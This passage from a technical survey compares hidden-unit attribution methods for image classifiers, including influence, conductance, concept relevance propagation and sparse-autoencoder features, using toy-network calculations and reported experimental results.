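The method then computes pixel maps for only the most influential units. In one example, Leino and colleagues took the difference between VGG-16's outputs for "sports car" and "convertible" and picked the two units in layer conv4_1 that most influenced it. The map for the more influential unit highlighted the car's hard top, as a person would expect, but a few examples that match expectations are weak evidence for the method.

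Their numerical test concerns the ranking. They kept the most influential units in VGG-16's first dense layer, both positive and negative, and set the others to zero. They then measured recall, the share of a class's photographs that the network still recognised:

| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
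| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision was 1.0 throughout, so the higher recall did not come from labelling everything as the class. Leino and colleagues searched for the number of units that gave the best recall, which inflates the recall of both reduced networks. The comparison between influence and activation is fairer because they ran the search for each. It supports the claim that strong activity is a poor sign of relevance, but it provides little evidence about pixel maps, since the units in a dense layer have no positions.

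Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, object that influence doesn't account for how active a unit is. In the four-pixel network, filter A's third unit outputs zero but has a weight of 2, the same as the active units. The sign of the influence can also mislead. If a hidden unit computes −x and the output repeats that value, the output at x = 1 is −1, but the unit's influence is +1.

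Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity and need not add up to the output. They suspect that both kinds of measure are useful. This dispute about hidden units involves the same distinction as the one between a pixel's gradient and its contribution.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose conductance, which extends Integrated Gradients to hidden units. For unit y and pixel i, it is

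Cond_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα

where F is the class score and both derivatives are taken at x′ + α(x − x′), on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the image x. The product inside the integral is one term of the chain rule. Conductance therefore answers both questions at once, and its values for all pixels form a map of the part of the class score that flows through the unit. Adding them up gives the unit's total conductance. The totals for a layer add up to the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline.

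With a black baseline, the calculation for the four-pixel network is short because dimming the image towards black doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. Filter A's map is the pixel values times 2∇a, which is (6, 0, 0, 0), and filter B's map is (0, 0, 0, −2). The maps total 6 and −2, which add up to the class score of 4.

Captum follows the formula closely. At each step along the line, its code multiplies the unit's gradient with respect to the pixels by the class score's gradient with respect to the unit, then adds up the products. The selector must pick one unit rather than sum a feature map, because the class score has a gradient with respect to each unit but not with respect to their sum. To get a map for a whole filter, the user adds up the maps of its units.

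To test conductance, Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 ImageNet images and removed filters with high conductance from an Inception network. Removing an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters was enough to change the predicted label. Only three images needed more than ten. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest influence, the label changed on only five images.

A second comparison is less flattering. They removed filters one at a time and correlated each measure with the resulting drop in the class score:

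| Measure | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Influence | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Gradient × activation, the simplest product, beat conductance in the test that removes single filters. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that this test artificially favours gradient × activation, because removing a filter is much like taking a gradient in one large step. They prefer to select a few filters for each of five classes and train a small classifier on those filters alone. Over four such tasks, conductance reached 68.9% with five filters, against 56.9% for gradient × activation. With 20 filters, conductance reached 87.8% and gradient × activation 84.4%. Each task had only about 100 test images, so this smaller gap could be due to chance.

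Cost was the first practical objection. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited the removal test to 100 images because their implementation scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, prove that a unit's total conductance equals a much simpler sum over the steps of the path:

Σ (∂F/∂y) × (change in y during the step)

This needs no pixel gradients, so it gives only the unit's total. A user who wants the pixel map still has to do the longer calculation.

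Shrikumar and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT outperformed conductance on handwritten digits. They used each method to predict how the output would change when they reset the 10% of units furthest from their baseline values. DeepLIFT's average error was 8% lower in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the second, and it ran many times faster. However, it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

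A more fundamental objection is that the images along the path from black to the photograph may be unlike anything in the training data. Leino and colleagues regard a network's behaviour on such images as unpredictable, yet conductance gives it the same weight as behaviour near the photograph.

### Following one filter's share with relevance

Concept relevance propagation starts from the class and lets the signal continue to the pixels through chosen filters only. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, build it on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides each unit's relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they added to it. Their version inserts a mask:

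R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) × m_j × R_j

Here z_ij is the amount that input i adds to unit j, and z_j is the total. The mask m_j is 1 for units of the chosen filter and 0 for the others in that layer. All other layers pass relevance on as usual, so one backward pass produces the map for one filter and one class.

The same mask works with the plain gradient, where it returns the separate terms of the chain rule. For class 1 in the four-pixel network, the results are:

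| Map | Filter A | Filter B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's share of the class gradient | (2, 0, −2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (2, 0, −1, −1) |
| Conductance, black baseline | (6, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, −2) | (6, 0, 0, −2) |
| Concept relevance, basic rule | (6, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, −2) | (6, 0, 0, −2) |

The last two rows agree because this network has no biases. They can differ in larger networks, especially because relevance propagation has several other rules for dividing a unit's relevance.

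Achtibat and colleagues describe a case in which a filter's activation does not show how the network uses it for a given class. Four filters in VGG-16 respond to buttons, and their activation maps on a photograph of a remote control look partly alike. For the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons received positive relevance, and a filter for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. The fourth filter, number 446, was active but received none, although it mattered for the class "typewriter keyboard". On a photograph of a laptop, with "laptop" as the class, the signs were almost reversed. The activation maps alone would have highlighted buttons each time without showing these differences in relevance.

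A filter's use can also vary by class. Filter 361 in a late layer of VGG-16 responds to thin white strokes. Achtibat and colleagues found that it acts as a shortcut for safes, whistles and mops by detecting watermarks in their photographs, but that it also detects a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting the filter to remove the shortcut could therefore harm the recognition of pumas.

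In their user study, they trained one VGG-16 to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. Participants, 25 for each method, saw explanations and judged whether the border had affected the prediction:

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

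Guessing would give 50%. Participants did best with the concept explanations but rated them the least clear. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident and the least accurate. The study does not isolate the value of the pixel maps, because the concept group also saw example images for each filter, chosen because the filter had been highly relevant in them. These images may account for much of the group's advantage.

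The main objection is that the method treats each filter as one concept. Achtibat and colleagues adopt this as a simplification and acknowledge that sets of filters may encode a concept together. If a filter responds to several unrelated patterns, its conditional map still shows where the relevance went, but its label may be wrong. The method also has the weaknesses of relevance propagation. Sixt and colleagues found that several propagation rules lose information about the starting signal as relevance passes back toward the input, so maps for different filters could look more alike than they should.

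### Directions across many filters

If a concept is spread over several filters, the target can combine those filters. A direction v assigns a number v_k to each filter k, and the selector places that number on all the filter's units or only on the unit at one position. The gradient is linear in the selector, so the map for a direction is the sum of the filter maps, each multiplied by its v_k.

In the four-pixel network, the direction (1, −1) has the target a − b. Its map is (1, 0, −1, 0) − (0, 0, −1, 1) = (1, 0, 0, −1), and its value always equals x₁ − x₄, the fall in brightness from the first pixel to the last. Neither filter measures this alone. The class scores z₁ and z₂ are also directions, (2, −1) and (−1, 1). In software, a map for a direction therefore lies between a map for a single filter and a map for a class.

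Whether a class uses the direction v depends on the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move along v. This rate is the sum of the class's weights, each multiplied by the matching v_k. For z₁ and v = (1, −1), the rate is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3.

Meaningful directions are hard to find. One approach starts from a concept someone already has in mind, such as stripes. Hesse and colleagues explain that a concept activation vector comes from training a simple classifier to separate the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. This approach requires labelled examples and can only find concepts that someone thought to look for.

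Sparse autoencoders need no labels. As *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) explains, they write activations as combinations of a few elements from a dictionary that has more elements than the layer has dimensions. In a common design, feature j has the value

f_j = ReLU(w_j · h + b_j)

where h holds the activations of all filters at one position. The autoencoder then rebuilds h by adding up the features' dictionary vectors d_j, each multiplied by f_j, and a constant.

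As with a filter, we can ask which pixels drive a feature and how the feature affects the class. The weights w_j determine the first, and the dictionary vector d_j determines the second. The feature's saliency map is the sum of the filter maps at that position, weighted by w_j, or blank if the feature is inactive. A user who computes the map from d_j because that is the vector on display gets the map of a different target.

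The class map splits into feature maps much as it splits into unit maps, but with a remainder. Writing e for the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild,

∇S_c = Σ_j (g · d_j) ∇f_j + Σ_k g_k ∇e_k

where g holds the class's weights g_k = ∂S_c/∂h_k, and both sums also run over positions. A small error e does not guarantee a small second term, because a function with small values can still have steep gradients.

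### Do these targets give better maps?

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an autoencoder on the final feature stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network that classified aircraft. Some of its features matched recognisable aircraft parts, but others responded to several patterns or to a part together with its surroundings. The evidence for a prediction was also often spread over many features and regions, in which case a map for one feature would show only a fragment of what affects the class.

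*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of cross-layer superposition, in which a feature extends over more than one layer, so no direction within a single layer fully captures it.

The features also depend on how the autoencoder is trained. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), giving more weight to the cleaner dimensions of a ResNet-18 made the features noticeably more consistent in the kind of image they responded to. The ResNet-18 itself stayed the same, so two users who train their autoencoders differently could get different targets, and different maps, from one network, whereas a filter index would refer to the same filter for both.

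More favourable reports come mostly from other kinds of model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) calls the features valid and interpretable, based on evidence from models such as the image encoder DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies vision transformers and treats the features as hypotheses that still need testing.

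The improvement is itself hard to measure. A popular score rates a feature as monosemantic if a separate encoder network gives similar representations to the images that activate it. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) shows that this score depends strongly on the choice of encoder. Some encoders inflate it because they place all images in a narrow range of directions, so that even unrelated images have similar representations. A more direct check is to combine several objects in a collage and see whether each object has a feature that activates when it is present.

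Melander and colleagues ran the most thorough causal test. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed every ResNet-50 channel's contribution to the highest class score and summed it over positions. They then applied a sparse autoencoder to these contributions to find modes, which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. These modes tracked ImageNet classes more closely than single channels or modes found from activations did. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

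Part of this advantage over activations is built in, because each contribution refers to the score of the predicted class. The data therefore contain information about the prediction even though the autoencoder never receives a label. The removal test is stronger evidence because it changes the network and measures the effect. It addresses the second question by showing that groups of channels are a good guide to what a class depends on.

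The evidence that sparse features give clearer pixel maps is weaker. The scores and removal tests above concern which images activate a feature or which channels affect a class, and a feature can do well on both while its gradient map remains as speckled as a filter's. A direct comparison would use the same photographs to compute one map for a sparse feature and one for the best-matching single filter, then cover the area each map marks. The better map is the one for which covering the marked area causes the larger drop in that map's own target, relative to covering a random area of the same size. Repeating the test with random directions would show how much of any gain comes from the autoencoder and how much from combining many filters.
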